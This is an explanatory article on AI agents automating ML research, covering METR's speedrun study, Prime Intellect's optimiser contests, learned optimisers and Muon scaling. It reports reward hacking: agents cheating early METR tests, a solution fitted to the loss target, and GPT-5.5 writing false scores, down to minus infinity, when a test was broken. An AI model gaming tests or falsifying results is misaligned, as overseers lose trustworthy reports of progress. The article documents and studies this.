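The maintainer called the faster data loader the "coolest one". GPT-5.5 found it by measuring how long each training step took, much as a human engineer would. The maintainer would accept seven of the ten changes that METR listed, but he described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said it would be less useful for other models. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of a few settings. Human contributors more often change the architecture or the way the system runs. However, METR suspects that large improvements have become harder for anyone to find.

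If only the mergeable part counts, Opus 4.8 gained about 0.9% and GPT-5.5 about 0.5%. A person would charge $2,250 for the first gain and $1,250 for the second, so the models' horizons can't be higher than those amounts. Even the original $3,300 is little more than 1% of the cost of the labour that people have put into the contest.

### When luck or a trick looks like progress

An agent that tests hundreds of changes will find some that look good by chance, because training times vary slightly from run to run. A loop that keeps the best score therefore favours lucky runs. Suppose that none of 650 variants helps and that random variation in a single run is typically 0.3% (an invented figure). The best of the 650 will still appear about 0.9% faster, which at METR's price would look like more than $2,000 of human work.

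Averaging eight runs per variant would shrink the false gain to about 0.3% but wouldn't remove it, because the agent would still choose the variant with the luckiest average. Fresh runs of the chosen variant remove it, because earlier luck doesn't affect them. In this example, 40 fresh runs would show an average gain near zero, with a typical error of 0.05%.

METR took both precautions. It told the agents to confirm promising changes with eight runs, and afterwards it ran every solution reported as progress at least 40 more times. It also re-ran the three best intermediate solutions for each $500 spent. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared. GPT-5.5's changes had seemed to add up to a 1.6–1.7% gain, but the finished solution gained only about 1%. Part of that gap may be due to the changes interfering with each other.

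Differences between machines can be bigger than the gains being measured. In one recent record, the old code had an official time of 86.10 seconds but took 86.74 on the contributor's machine. The new code took 86.22 seconds on that machine, which was 0.52 seconds (0.6%) faster than the old code but still slower than the official record. The contest compares old and new code on the same hardware, so it subtracted 0.52 seconds from the old record and set the new one at 85.58.

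Fresh runs don't catch changes that reliably save time by exploiting the rules. Loss fluctuates during training, so an agent can save time by stopping at the first check that reaches 3.28, even if the loss has only dipped there briefly. GPT-5.5 froze part of its model once the loss came within about 0.001 of the target, which skipped some of the calculation in the last few steps. The maintainer considered late freezing reasonable in itself, but he would reject this version because it was fitted so closely to the target.

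Agents also tried to cheat more directly in early versions of METR's task. In response, METR moved the timer and the test into protected files and began checking that the model was untrained when the clock started. It also stopped accepting a loss reported by the agent's code, which now has to return the model's raw predictions so that METR's program can calculate the loss. Anyone who runs a loop like autoresearch needs similar protections, because an agent that can edit its own test may improve the score without improving the model.

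The agents' memory of past records is harder to deal with. METR first started some runs from record 12, a five-minute record from November 2024, and found that the agents knew about later records. Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one. GPT-5.5 used changes very similar to those in three later records without saying where they came from. METR did not count those runs as evidence. None of the models knew of any records after number 78 when METR asked.

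Starting late creates a different problem: agents had already contributed to record 78's code, which probably lowers the measured horizons.

OpenAI and Anthropic may also have trained their models on the speedrun itself, and neither has said whether it did. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) shows that this is possible. It describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning on the same contest. The agent proposes changes, a separate model writes the code, and the reward depends on how soon training reaches 3.28. An agent trained this way could do well in the speedrun and much worse on an unfamiliar training script. Ideally, METR would measure horizons on several hard problems, which would make the effect easier to spot.

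### Earlier results and newer models

Before the speedrun study, *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) had already found that agents did better than people when time was short, and worse when there was more of it. It compared agents with 61 human experts on seven research engineering tasks. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agents. The agents ran on o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both long since replaced.

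The 32-hour result is less impressive than it sounds because it takes the best of several separate attempts, each up to eight hours long. Most of the agents' solutions were no better than the starting code, but the agents submitted new ones more than ten times as fast as the experts and occasionally found an excellent one. RE-Bench also compares costs in dollars, but it leaves out the cost of experiments, which made up most of the total in the speedrun study.

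*The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) tested whether agents could reproduce speedups that people had already found. Each agent started from the code of one speedrun record and had 20 steps to match the next. Without hints, agents recovered no more than 20% of the human speedup. Pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) was the most helpful hint, but large gaps remained. The best agent's performance dropped sharply when it had to build on its own earlier results.

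Those agents struggled to reproduce changes that were already public. About a year later, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made small new improvements to code that people had been refining for almost two years. The tests are too different to give a rate of progress, but agents have clearly improved.

METR's horizons don't cover the newest models, Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. In Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, which tested models on an optimiser-only version of the speedrun, Fable 5 closed 81.7% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39.4% for Opus 4.8. These results have no dollar figure attached, so they can't be converted into horizons. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are also getting harder to measure.

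The Decoder expects Opus 5's efficiency to affect its horizon, citing Anthropic's claim that the model needs 26% fewer compute steps for similar performance. The figures for Opus 4.8 suggest the effect would be very small. Opus 5 would have a much longer horizon only if it found improvements that Opus 4.8 couldn't find on any budget.

If agents eventually beat people at every budget, the two curves won't cross and there will be no expenditure horizon. The horizon also becomes unreliable shortly before that, because a small measurement error can move the crossing a long way when the curves are nearly parallel. METR suggests a measure that would still work, which divides what a person would charge to reach a given score by what the agent spent. For Opus 4.8's full run, that is $3,750 divided by $10,000, or about 0.4. A ratio above 1 would mean the agent was cheaper.

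Like the apple-picking model, all of these tests compare people working alone with agents working alone. METR expects a person who uses agents sensibly to do better than either, but it has only sketched that curve, not measured it. In one case from its earlier research, people did worse with AI than without it. Testing the same researchers with and without agents would be more informative than another autonomous run, though METR notes that such experiments are hard to organise.

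### What these prices mean for a training budget

The break-even rule can now use these measured costs. If a person charges $2,500 for a 1% gain and the whole gain transfers, the work pays for itself on any training run above $250,000. The table's figures for agents are based on the assumptions that a full run costs $10,000, the whole gain transfers and nothing is spent on validation.

| Source of the gain | Cost | Gain | Break-even run |
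|---|---|---|---|
| A person | $2,500 | 1% | $250,000 |
| Opus 4.8, stopped at its horizon | $3,300 | 1.32% | $250,000 |
| Opus 4.8, full run | $10,000 | 1.5% | $670,000 |
| Opus 4.8, mergeable part | $10,000 | 0.9% | $1.1m |
| GPT-5.5, full run | $10,000 | 1% | $1m |
| GPT-5.5, mergeable part | $10,000 | 0.5% | $2m |

The first two break-even runs match because an agent's horizon is defined as the point where it has cost as much as a person would have for the same gain. Beyond that point, Opus 4.8 spent another $6,700 to gain between 0.1% and 0.2%. On a $50 million training run, even 0.1% is worth $50,000, so the extra spending would still pay for itself. But $6,700 of human work would buy about 2.7%, worth over $1.3 million. A company should therefore switch to people if it can hire suitable ones, and otherwise let the agent continue.

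Even the worst case in the table breaks even on a training run of $2 million, a tiny fraction of what frontier training costs. Validation affects the break-even point far more than the choice between people and agents does. With the $200,000 validation run from the earlier example, the mergeable part of Opus 4.8's gain would need a training run of about $23 million to break even. If only a fifth of that gain survived in the larger model, the training run would have to cost about $117 million.

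## Using a loop to tune the optimiser

An optimiser is a good target for an improvement loop because its code is very short and every training run uses it. Researchers automated the search for better optimisers before language models could write useful code. One of those searches produced an optimiser that Google put into production. Another used far more computing time, but the result was disappointing.

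### One update of AdamW

The one-line update rule given earlier works poorly for large models, because the gradient from a single batch of text is noisy and some weights get much larger gradients than others. AdamW handles both problems by keeping two running averages for every weight. With g for the current gradient and w for the weight, one update is

m = β₁ × (old m) + (1 − β₁) × g

v = β₂ × (old v) + (1 − β₂) × g²

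new w = w − η × (m / (√v + ε) + λ × w)

Here m is the average recent gradient and v is the average recent squared gradient. The learning rate is η, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The last term, weight decay, pulls every weight slightly towards zero, and λ sets how strongly. With the usual values of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m covers roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. (Working versions also correct both averages early in training, because they start at zero.)

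Dividing m by √v makes the size of a weight's gradient almost irrelevant to how far the weight moves. If the gradient is always 2, m and √v are both 2, so the weight moves by η. It also moves by η if the gradient is always 0.002. But if the gradient keeps flipping between 2 and −2, m stays close to zero and the weight hardly moves.

The settings β₁, β₂, η and λ are the easiest things for a loop to change. It can also change the schedule, which varies the learning rate during training. A common schedule raises the rate over the first 5% of steps and then gradually lowers it. A loop can make a larger change by rewriting the formula or replacing it with a neural network.

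### Lion, a formula from a program search

Rewriting the formula is harder than tuning it, but it can bring larger gains. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) wrote AdamW as a program of nine short statements and used an evolutionary search to improve it. The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle it picked two at random, copied the better one, and added, deleted or altered a statement in the copy. The copy then replaced the oldest program.

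The search scored each program by using it to train a small model, which took up to 20 minutes on one TPU v2, an early version of Google's AI chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but about 89% duplicated the calculations of earlier ones, so only 20,000 to 30,000 needed testing. A search ran on 100 chips for three days, and several searches together used about 3,000 chip-days, or 72,000 chip-hours.

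Chen and colleagues also ran a search that could change only AdamW's settings. It had four times as much compute as the search that could change the formula, but did clearly worse on the small test tasks. Random guessing also did badly, with the best of two million random programs well behind AdamW.

The optimiser that came out of this work is called Lion:

u = sign(0.9 × m + 0.1 × g)

new w = w − η × (u + λ × w)

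new m = 0.99 × m + 0.01 × g

The sign function returns +1 or −1, so apart from weight decay every weight moves by the same amount at each step. Lion has no v, so it stores one number per weight, while AdamW stores two. In one case that cut the number of chips needed to train an image model from 16 to 8. Each step was also usually 2–15% faster.

Chen and colleagues simplified the search's program by hand. The program divided m by √(m²), which is a roundabout way of taking the sign of m, and calculated a hyperbolic cosine that it never used. They removed both, along with two other functions that made no difference to quality.

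They also had to choose programs that still worked on larger tasks. As a search went on, its programs kept scoring better on the small tasks even after they had begun to do worse on tasks about 500 times larger. This happened early in half of the 50 searches they examined. They therefore tested promising programs on a task 10 times larger than the small ones. Only programs that beat the baseline there moved on to a task 100 times larger than the small ones.

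Lion's gains varied a lot between types of model. It cut compute by up to a factor of five for pretraining some image models, 2.3 for image generators and two for small language models. But when Chen and colleagues trained language models of 1.1 to 7.5 billion weights on a much larger collection of text, Lion achieved no better loss than Adafactor, a memory-saving relative of Adam. The models trained with Lion still scored slightly higher on language tests, and the largest gained an average of 0.4 points across 21 understanding tasks.

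Under the break-even rule, a search that uses 72,000 chip-hours recovers that compute if it halves the compute needed for a run that would otherwise take 144,000 chip-hours. If the search saves nothing, as measured by loss on those larger language models, no run is big enough to recover it. Google also used Lion in the system that predicts which search adverts people will click. Lion's abrupt switch between +1 and −1 can stop some models from converging, and *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a variant that smooths the switch.

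A later evolutionary search, described in *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025), found an optimiser that also uses signs but keeps some of Adam's averaging. Its evolved settings, β₁ = 0.855 and β₂ = 0.936, average over only about 7 and 16 steps, possibly because the test runs lasted just 500 steps, half the period that AdamW's v normally covers. The paper acknowledges that these settings need testing on longer runs before anyone relies on them.

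### VeLO, an optimiser made of neural networks

*VeLO* (Metz, Harrison and colleagues, 2022) replaced the formula with neural networks. For each weight in the model, a tiny network calculates the next change from information about recent gradients. A larger network, with one copy for each of the model's weight matrices, sets the tiny networks' weights. It also receives the current loss and the share of training completed, so it can learn its own schedule.

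Training a learned optimiser, called meta-training, takes a lot of compute because each test is a whole training run. Metz and colleagues made small random changes to the optimiser's weights and used each version to train a model. They then shifted the optimiser's weights towards those of the versions that ended with the lowest loss. Each shift used 10,000 to 40,000 tasks.

This took 1,000 to 4,000 chips about four weeks. The total was around 4,000 TPU-months, or 2.9 million chip-hours, about 40 times as many as Lion's search used, though on different chips. *Celo2* (2026), a later paper on learned optimisers, estimates this total at roughly ten times the compute used to train GPT-3.

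VeLO with no tuning was faster than Adam with a tuned learning rate on all 83 small tasks, and more than four times faster on about half of them. It fell behind on models with more than about 500 million weights and on runs longer than 200,000 steps. On an 8-billion-weight language model, it was unstable and did worse than Adafactor, which nobody had tuned for the task.

Metz and colleagues also tried recursive self-improvement directly, using VeLO to meta-train a new copy of itself on about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, but the process became unstable after about 500 steps. This failure shows that an optimiser can be good at training ordinary models and still be bad at training a new copy of itself. VeLO did manage to train an older and simpler type of learned optimiser, which kept improving throughout the test. Metz and colleagues thought this promising but lacked the resources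 to study it carefully.

### Was VeLO worth the cost?

In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023), Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues independently tested VeLO on four tasks from MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks. They compared it with five standard optimisers at their default settings and concluded that VeLO wasn't consistently better and wasn't faster at reducing the training loss.

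They also disputed the claim that VeLO needs no tuning. The user has to specify in advance how many steps the run will last, and VeLO changes its behaviour accordingly. It reached the training target on one task only when they specified the full number of steps, and on another only when they specified 75% of the full number.

VeLO looks better in the detailed results than in the conclusions. Within the time limit, Adam reached the training target on all four tasks and VeLO on only one. On data held back from training, VeLO reached the target on three tasks, compared with two for the best of its rivals and one for Adam. People usually care more about performance on held-back data. Rezk and colleagues suspect that VeLO did well there partly because it was slow and completed fewer steps in the time allowed, which gave it less opportunity to overfit the training data.

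VeLO is most likely to recoup the compute used to train it if it replaces tuning. Metz and colleagues tried 15 learning rates for each hand-designed optimiser. If one VeLO run replaces fifteen one-hour Adam runs, it saves 14 chip-hours, so VeLO would need about 210,000 such jobs to save as much compute as its training used. That's possible for a free tool, but a few very large runs could have saved the same amount much faster than these small jobs, and VeLO works badly on very large runs.

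### Learned optimisers for a few dollars

Meta-training has since become cheap. *Celo* (2025) describes a learned optimiser that took 24 GPU-hours to meta-train on a small, fixed set of tasks. The one in *Celo2* took 4.5 GPU-hours, about $7 to $14 at the H100 prices used earlier. *Celo2* reports that this optimiser beat both VeLO and a well-tuned AdamW, and that it worked on a language model with 1.3 billion weights, a million times larger than the tasks used for meta-training.

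Better meta-training can improve these optimisers further. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) trains the learned optimiser on four tiny image tasks, partly by having it imitate AdamW or Muon. This improved Celo2's performance on much larger models. Muon still reached the lowest validation loss in the language-model tests, so learned optimisers have not yet been shown to beat the best hand-designed one.

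The computing burden has also moved from the search to the training runs. The optimiser in *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) took only 0.87 hours to meta-train on an Nvidia B200, a newer chip than the H100. But on a GPT model, each training step took 2.336 times as long as with Adam. The optimiser also stored 466 MB of data, compared with 55 MB for Adam.

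Suppose a new optimiser makes each step take k times as long and reduces the number of steps by a share s. The new training time, as a multiple of the old one, is

k × (1 − s)

With k = 2.336, the optimiser has to cut the number of steps by more than 57% to save any time. On BERT, an older type of language model, k was 1.135, so a cut of 12% would be enough. The GPT steps needed only 17% more arithmetic than with Adam, so faster code might remove much of the delay. Until then, the optimiser could make a large run more expensive, even if finding it cost almost nothing.

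### Agents that edit the training script

An agent can do any of this by editing a training script, and it can read earlier results before deciding what to try next. Karpathy's autoresearch started with a script that already used Muon and AdamW together. In his announcement, which Garry's List reproduced in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, he describes the agent looking for better settings for the architecture, optimiser and all the hyperparameters.

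Bhavsar's *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* reports that the loop made about 700 attempts and kept 20 changes. Together the changes cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, and they also worked on a model twice as deep. These figures deserve some caution because they come from a survey of the field, not directly from Karpathy. Bhavsar calls the attempts overnight experiments, but 700 five-minute runs take 58 hours on one chip. The 11% covers every kind of change, and Bhavsar doesn't say how much came from changes to the optimiser.

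If the figures are right, the loop would pay for itself on any training run that costs more than about $15,000, as long as the whole gain transferred. The 58 chip-hours would cost $88 to $175, and the agent would add about $1,500 at the earlier estimate of $2.20 in tokens per edit.

A loop like this needs a comparison with random search, because some random changes will also help. Saponati (2026), in *research loops and self-improvement*, ran such a loop with three OpenAI models, repeating each experiment ten times over about four hours. GPT-5.5 did better than a program that picked hyperparameter values at random, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse. A lighter model, GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, roughly matched GPT-5.5 and completed more experiments on average. The most effective change was making the trained model deeper, but GPT-5.3-Codex mostly tuned the learning rate.

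Saponati then broke the test on purpose. When the test returned the same score every time, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex often detected the fault and eventually began writing false scores into the results, with GPT-5.5 entering lower and lower scores until it reached minus infinity. When the test returned random noise around a fixed value, none of the models detected the fault.

### Prime Intellect's first optimiser runs

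Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models and builds tools for them, has run the largest public experiments on optimisers. It used the optimiser-only version of the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants may change only the optimiser, the schedule, the starting weights and some related settings. The target loss is still 3.28, but contestants try to reach it in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes.

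In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026), Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked on the problem for two weeks with internet access. They made about 10,000 training runs and used 14,000 hours on H200s, the H100's successor. Even at H100 prices, those hours would cost $21,000 to $42,000. Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps and GPT-5.5 to 2,950, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

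Much of that success depended on other people's ideas. Both agents could read contestants' published entries, and their best recipes relied on optimiser variants from those entries. In one phase, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, and neither agent improved on the baseline. Staff also intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes to restart an agent or stop it from breaking the rules. Opus often stopped as though the work were finished, once leaving its loop idle for two and a half hours.

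### The same loop with 18 models

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026, reports 153 autonomous runs with 18 models, all without internet access. Each run used a machine with eight H200s. The agents received a training script, a rulebook and an instruction to keep beating their best result. They knew a better method existed but couldn't look it up.

To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random seeds. The average loss had to be below 3.27859, slightly stricter than the target of 3.28, so the chance of passing by luck was about one in a thousand. Under this rule the starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, although the public leaderboard lists it at 3,250. The human record of 2,600 steps was still unconfirmed when Prime Intellect published its results.

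These are some of the best runs. The gap is the 690 steps between the starting recipe and the human record.

| Model | Agent software | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Gap closed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Claude Code | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 |
| Opus 5 | Claude Code | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | Prime Agent | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52.2% | 3.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Kimi Code | 3,135 | 2,974 | 45.8% | 5.1 |
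| Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 |

Under the same rules, Fable 5 saved 564 steps and GPT-5.5 saved 56, but Fable 5 ran for eight times as long. After 24 hours, Fable 5 had saved 280 steps, five times as many as GPT-5.5, so a large difference remains when both models get equal time. Run length also depended partly on performance, because Prime Intellect usually started at least three runs per model and continued only the most promising one after a day.

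Small differences in the table mean little, because two runs of the same model with the same software typically ended up 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point. The two Kimi K3 results are 44 steps apart, so they don't show that one company's agent software is better than the other's. GPT-5.5's whole improvement is about as large as the usual gap between two runs.

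GPT-5.5 had done far better in May, reaching 2,950 steps, when it had two weeks, more computing power, help from staff and access to other contestants' work. The rules for checking results also differed, so nobody can say exactly how much each advantage contributed. Still, anyone using a loop on a real optimiser would probably let the agent read the literature, so the August results may understate what the weaker models could do in practice.

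Longer runs had mixed returns. Fable 5 saved 280 steps on its first day but only 284 over the next 7.7 days, or about 37 a day. Opus 4.8 saved 110 steps on its first day and then about 80 a day for two more days, so a buyer who judged it on the first day alone would have stopped much too early.

### What the stronger models did differently

Prime Intellect found that the agents' winning changes all resembled published ones, and none of the agents invented a fundamentally new method. The winning changes included better ways of rescaling the gradient, limits on the size of weights and updates, and schedules that kept the learning rate high for longer. Some agents also averaged the weights near the end of training.

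Most of the models had similar ideas, but the stronger ones tested them much more carefully. Weaker models often rejected an idea after a single run, or took a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was bad. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful change this way. The stronger models tested borderline ideas on three seeds and used all eight only when the result looked promising.

The models also revisited earlier decisions. Opus 5 set a new record by retuning β₂ after other parts of the recipe had changed. Kimi K3 removed two changes that had helped set its previous record, because a newer change had made them unnecessary. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that worked, it began testing pairs of changes that were harmful separately but helpful together. Retesting one idea late in its run saved 31 steps.

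Random variation between training runs made all of this harder. Prime Intellect gave the agents a slightly high estimate of this variation. In 62 of roughly 100 agent runs, the agent measured the variation itself, and most of the top results came from these runs. In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed gives slightly different results, because the chips' arithmetic isn't perfectly repeatable. These differences are much smaller than those between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed can reveal smaller gains for the same money.

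Calculations that needed little compute sometimes replaced training runs, but they could be misleading. Muon applies a polynomial repeatedly to each update, and Kimi K3 adjusted the polynomial's coefficients until the calculation was almost exact. In training, the more exact version gave a slightly worse loss, 3.28895 compared with 3.28684, and Kimi K3 rejected it.

The strongest models may also have done well partly because they had seen more research on optimisers. The models' training data ends at different dates, so some had probably seen more of it than others. Prime Intellect noted the difference but decided it mattered little, since most of the models found similar ideas.

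### What the savings are worth

Fable 5's best run used about 1,670 chip-hours and cut the number of steps by 17%. Opus 5 used about 560 chip-hours for an 11% cut, and GPT-5.5 used about 210 for a 1.7% cut. The figures below use $3 per chip-hour and add two abandoned one-day runs per model. They assume the whole gain transfers and steps take no longer than before, and they exclude the cost of tokens.

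| Model | Chip cost | Steps saved | Break-even run | Saving on a $50m run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $6,200 | 17.1% | $36,000 | $8.6m |
| Opus 5 | $2,800 | 11.2% | $25,000 | $5.6m |
| GPT-5.5 | $1,800 | 1.7% | $105,000 | $0.9m |

Fable 5's loop needs a larger training run to break even than Opus 5's, but it is worth much more to a company with a large run to train. Spending an extra $3,400 on computing would save another $3 million. Tokens would have to cost far more to change that, so a company should choose the model that finds the biggest improvement, even if its loop costs several times as much.

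The percentages are far larger than METR's 1–1.5% on the main speedrun, mostly because METR's agents began with a recent record, while Prime Intellect's began 690 steps behind the best known recipe. An AI company's own optimiser is probably much closer to optimal, so the same agents would find less to improve.

Counting steps also makes optimisers that need more work per step look better than they are. By the formula above, Fable 5's whole saving would disappear if its recipe made each step 21% slower. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from this kind of contest would scale up or be useful in training real models.

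## Checking that a small-scale gain survives in a large run

Prime Intellect's doubts matter because the savings worked out from its contest assume that the whole gain carries over to a far larger model. Often only part of it does. The transfer factor t from the break-even rule measures how much:

t = (share of compute saved in the large run) / (share of compute saved on the proxy model)

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared new optimisers with AdamW on models of several sizes. To reach the same loss as the best new optimiser, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as much training on models with 0.1 billion weights, but only about 1.1 times as much on models with 1.2 billion.

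The transfer factor t is a ratio of compute savings, so the speedups have to be converted to savings first. A 1.4-fold speedup saves 1 − 1/1.4 of the compute, or 28.6%, and a 1.1-fold speedup saves 9.1%, so t is 0.091/0.286, or about 0.32. A company that trusted the small model's result would expect to save $14.3 million on a $50 million run. If the gain shrank no further, it would save $4.5 million, which is still far more than most loops cost.

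A transfer factor above 1 means that the gain grew, and a negative one means that the change made the large run worse. The measure works badly for very big gains, because a saving can't exceed 100%. A change that saves 90% on a small model and 99% on a large one has a transfer factor of only 1.1, although the speedup rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. For such gains, it's better to compare the speedups directly.

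### Why gains change with scale

A loop tunes its changes for the model it tests them on, and the best settings for a small model are often wrong for a large one. Gains from fixing a poorly tuned script also vanish if the company's own script is already well tuned.

A fault that is harmless in a small model can also become serious in a larger one. SOAP is an optimiser that tracks how the gradients in a weight matrix vary together, uses this to rotate the gradient, and applies Adam's rule. To save time, its standard code updates the rotation only every ten steps or so, and leaves the newest gradient out of the update. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, found that this made the loss spike early in training when each step used a very large batch of text. In a model with 621 million weights, the spikes died down and training recovered. In a model with 8 billion weights,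 training failed and the result was much worse than AdamW's.

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA fixed this by updating the rotation at every step and including the current gradient. SOAP then did about as well as Muon. A test on the smaller model alone would have shown some bad spikes but an acceptable final loss, so a loop that checks only the final score would have accepted the unrepaired version.

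### How Muon works

Muon is the best example of a small-scale gain that survived. AdamW treats every weight separately, but most of a language model's weights belong to matrices, which turn one list of numbers into another. Muon updates each matrix as a whole. With W for the matrix and G for its gradient, the basic update is

M = μ × (old M) + G

O = orthogonalise(M)

new W = W − η × O

M is a running total of recent gradients, and μ is usually 0.95. A matrix stretches some inputs more than others. Orthogonalising, the unusual step, sets all the stretches to 1 without changing their directions.

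Suppose M has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). It turns the input (1, 1) into (10, 10) but (1, −1) into only (0.1, −0.1), so recent gradients have pushed 100 times harder in the first direction than in the second. Because all four entries are positive, AdamW with a steady gradient would move all four weights by the same amount, which would change how the model handles (1, 1) but not (1, −1). Muon replaces M with the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), which affect both inputs equally. Liu, Su and colleagues (2025) say in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* that this stops the weights from learning along only a few dominant directions.

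Calculating the stretches exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales M down and applies a polynomial to it five times, which changes each stretch x as follows:

x → 3.4445x − 4.7750x³ + 2.0315x⁵

Over five rounds, a stretch of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. That is only roughly 1, but Liu and colleagues found that ten rounds were more accurate and didn't improve training. Khona and colleagues did get a slightly lower loss from an exact calculation on a 30-billion-weight model, whereas Kimi K3's more exact version had done slightly worse in the speedrun.

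Muon stores one running value per weight, half as many as AdamW. Developers still use AdamW for the parts of the model that Muon doesn't suit, such as the embeddings, which represent each piece of text as a list of numbers.

### Moonshot's scaling study

When Liu and colleagues at Moonshot AI first tried Muon on larger models and more text, its advantage over AdamW shrank. The weights and the outputs of each layer kept growing until they left the range in which bf16, a 16-bit number format, is precise. The team therefore added AdamW's weight decay, which the original Muon lacked. In a test with 800 million weights and 100 billion tokens (pieces of text), plain Muon reduced the loss faster at first, but Muon with weight decay finished with a lower loss than either plain Muon or AdamW.

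They also found that the size of Muon's updates depended on the shape of the matrix. A typical entry in O is 1 divided by the square root of the matrix's longer side. That is 1/64 for a side of 4,096 and 1/128 for a side of 16,384, so big matrices would learn too slowly. Liu and colleagues corrected this with a scaling factor:

new W = W − η × (0.2 × √(longer side) × O + λ × W)

The typical update size before multiplying by the learning rate is now 0.2 for every matrix, within AdamW's usual range of 0.2 to 0.4. Developers can therefore reuse a learning rate and weight decay already tuned for AdamW when they train with Muon. PyTorch, a widely used training library, now offers Muon with this correction as an option.

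With both changes, Muon needed about 52% of AdamW's training compute to reach the same performance. Moonshot then used it to train Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only 3 billion of its 16 billion weights for each token. The company later trained Kimi K2 with a variant called MuonClip.

PyPI's *Muon opimizer*, the page for the optimiser's software package, reports a 1.35-fold improvement in the speedrun record, which is a 26% saving in time against the contest's previous recipe. Moonshot's 48% is a saving in arithmetic against its own AdamW baseline. Dividing the second saving by the first gives a transfer factor of about 1.9, but this is weak evidence that Muon's gain grew with scale, because the two savings measure different quantities against different baselines.

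Moonshot's experience shows that a low transfer factor can sometimes be fixed. Two short changes to Muon's formula produced a large saving, which a company that dropped Muon after the first disappointing test would have missed.

### When the baseline is badly tuned

Wen and colleagues thought many claims for new optimisers were inflated because researchers had tuned the new optimiser and neglected AdamW. Several papers had used the same training recipe, based on GPT-3's, for a model with about 100 million weights. Wen and colleagues made that recipe almost twice as fast by changing only AdamW's learning rate. Many of the papers they list had claimed a twofold speedup over AdamW.

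In an invented example, AdamW takes 100 chip-hours with its old learning rate and 50 with a good one, and a carefully tuned new optimiser takes 45. The new optimiser looks 2.2 times faster than untuned AdamW, but its real advantage is 1.1-fold because AdamW could have been tuned too.

Giving both optimisers identical settings isn't fair either, because in these tests Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1. Even a tuned baseline can mislead if something else in the code is wrong. Sophia's inventors had tuned the learning rate of AdamW, against which they compared their own optimiser, but their code didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than normal. With shuffled text, Wen and colleagues found no significant speedup from Sophia on models below 0.5 billion weights.

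To compare eleven optimisers fairly, Wen and colleagues tuned them in three stages. They began with six combinations of model size and amount of text, and changed one hyperparameter at a time, keeping a change if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. Most hyperparameters mattered little or had the same best value at every scale. AdamW had four that needed retuning as the scale changed (learning rate, warm-up, weight decay and batch size), while Muon had only the learning rate.

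They then tuned only those settings in six more combinations. Finally, they fitted a formula that predicts each setting's best value h from the number of weights N and tokens D:

h = α × N^(−A) × D^(−B) + β

They used the formula to choose settings for models with 1.2 billion weights. As a check, they tuned AdamW fully at that size, and the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best.

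With fair tuning, no optimiser was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. The fastest ones, including Muon and SOAP, all worked on whole matrices, but at 1.2 billion weights they were only about 1.1 times as fast as AdamW. A simple variant of AdamW did about as well at that size. Muon's lower loss also no longer improved its average on a set of ordinary language tests, where it scored 66.98 and AdamW scored 67.15.

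The ranking also depended on how much text the models were trained on. DeepMind's Chinchilla rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per weight. Muon was the best optimiser at up to four times that amount, but SOAP was better beyond that. Comparisons partway through training were also unreliable, because the loss curves of two optimisers can cross when the learning rate falls near the end.

Muon's shrinking gain suggested that it would lose its advantage in larger models. A straight line through the savings at 0.1 and 1.2 billion weights, with size on a logarithmic scale, reaches zero between 3 and 4 billion. Wen and colleagues made a more careful forecast from 16 runs and predicted that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights when trained on the usual amount of text.

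### What happened on larger models

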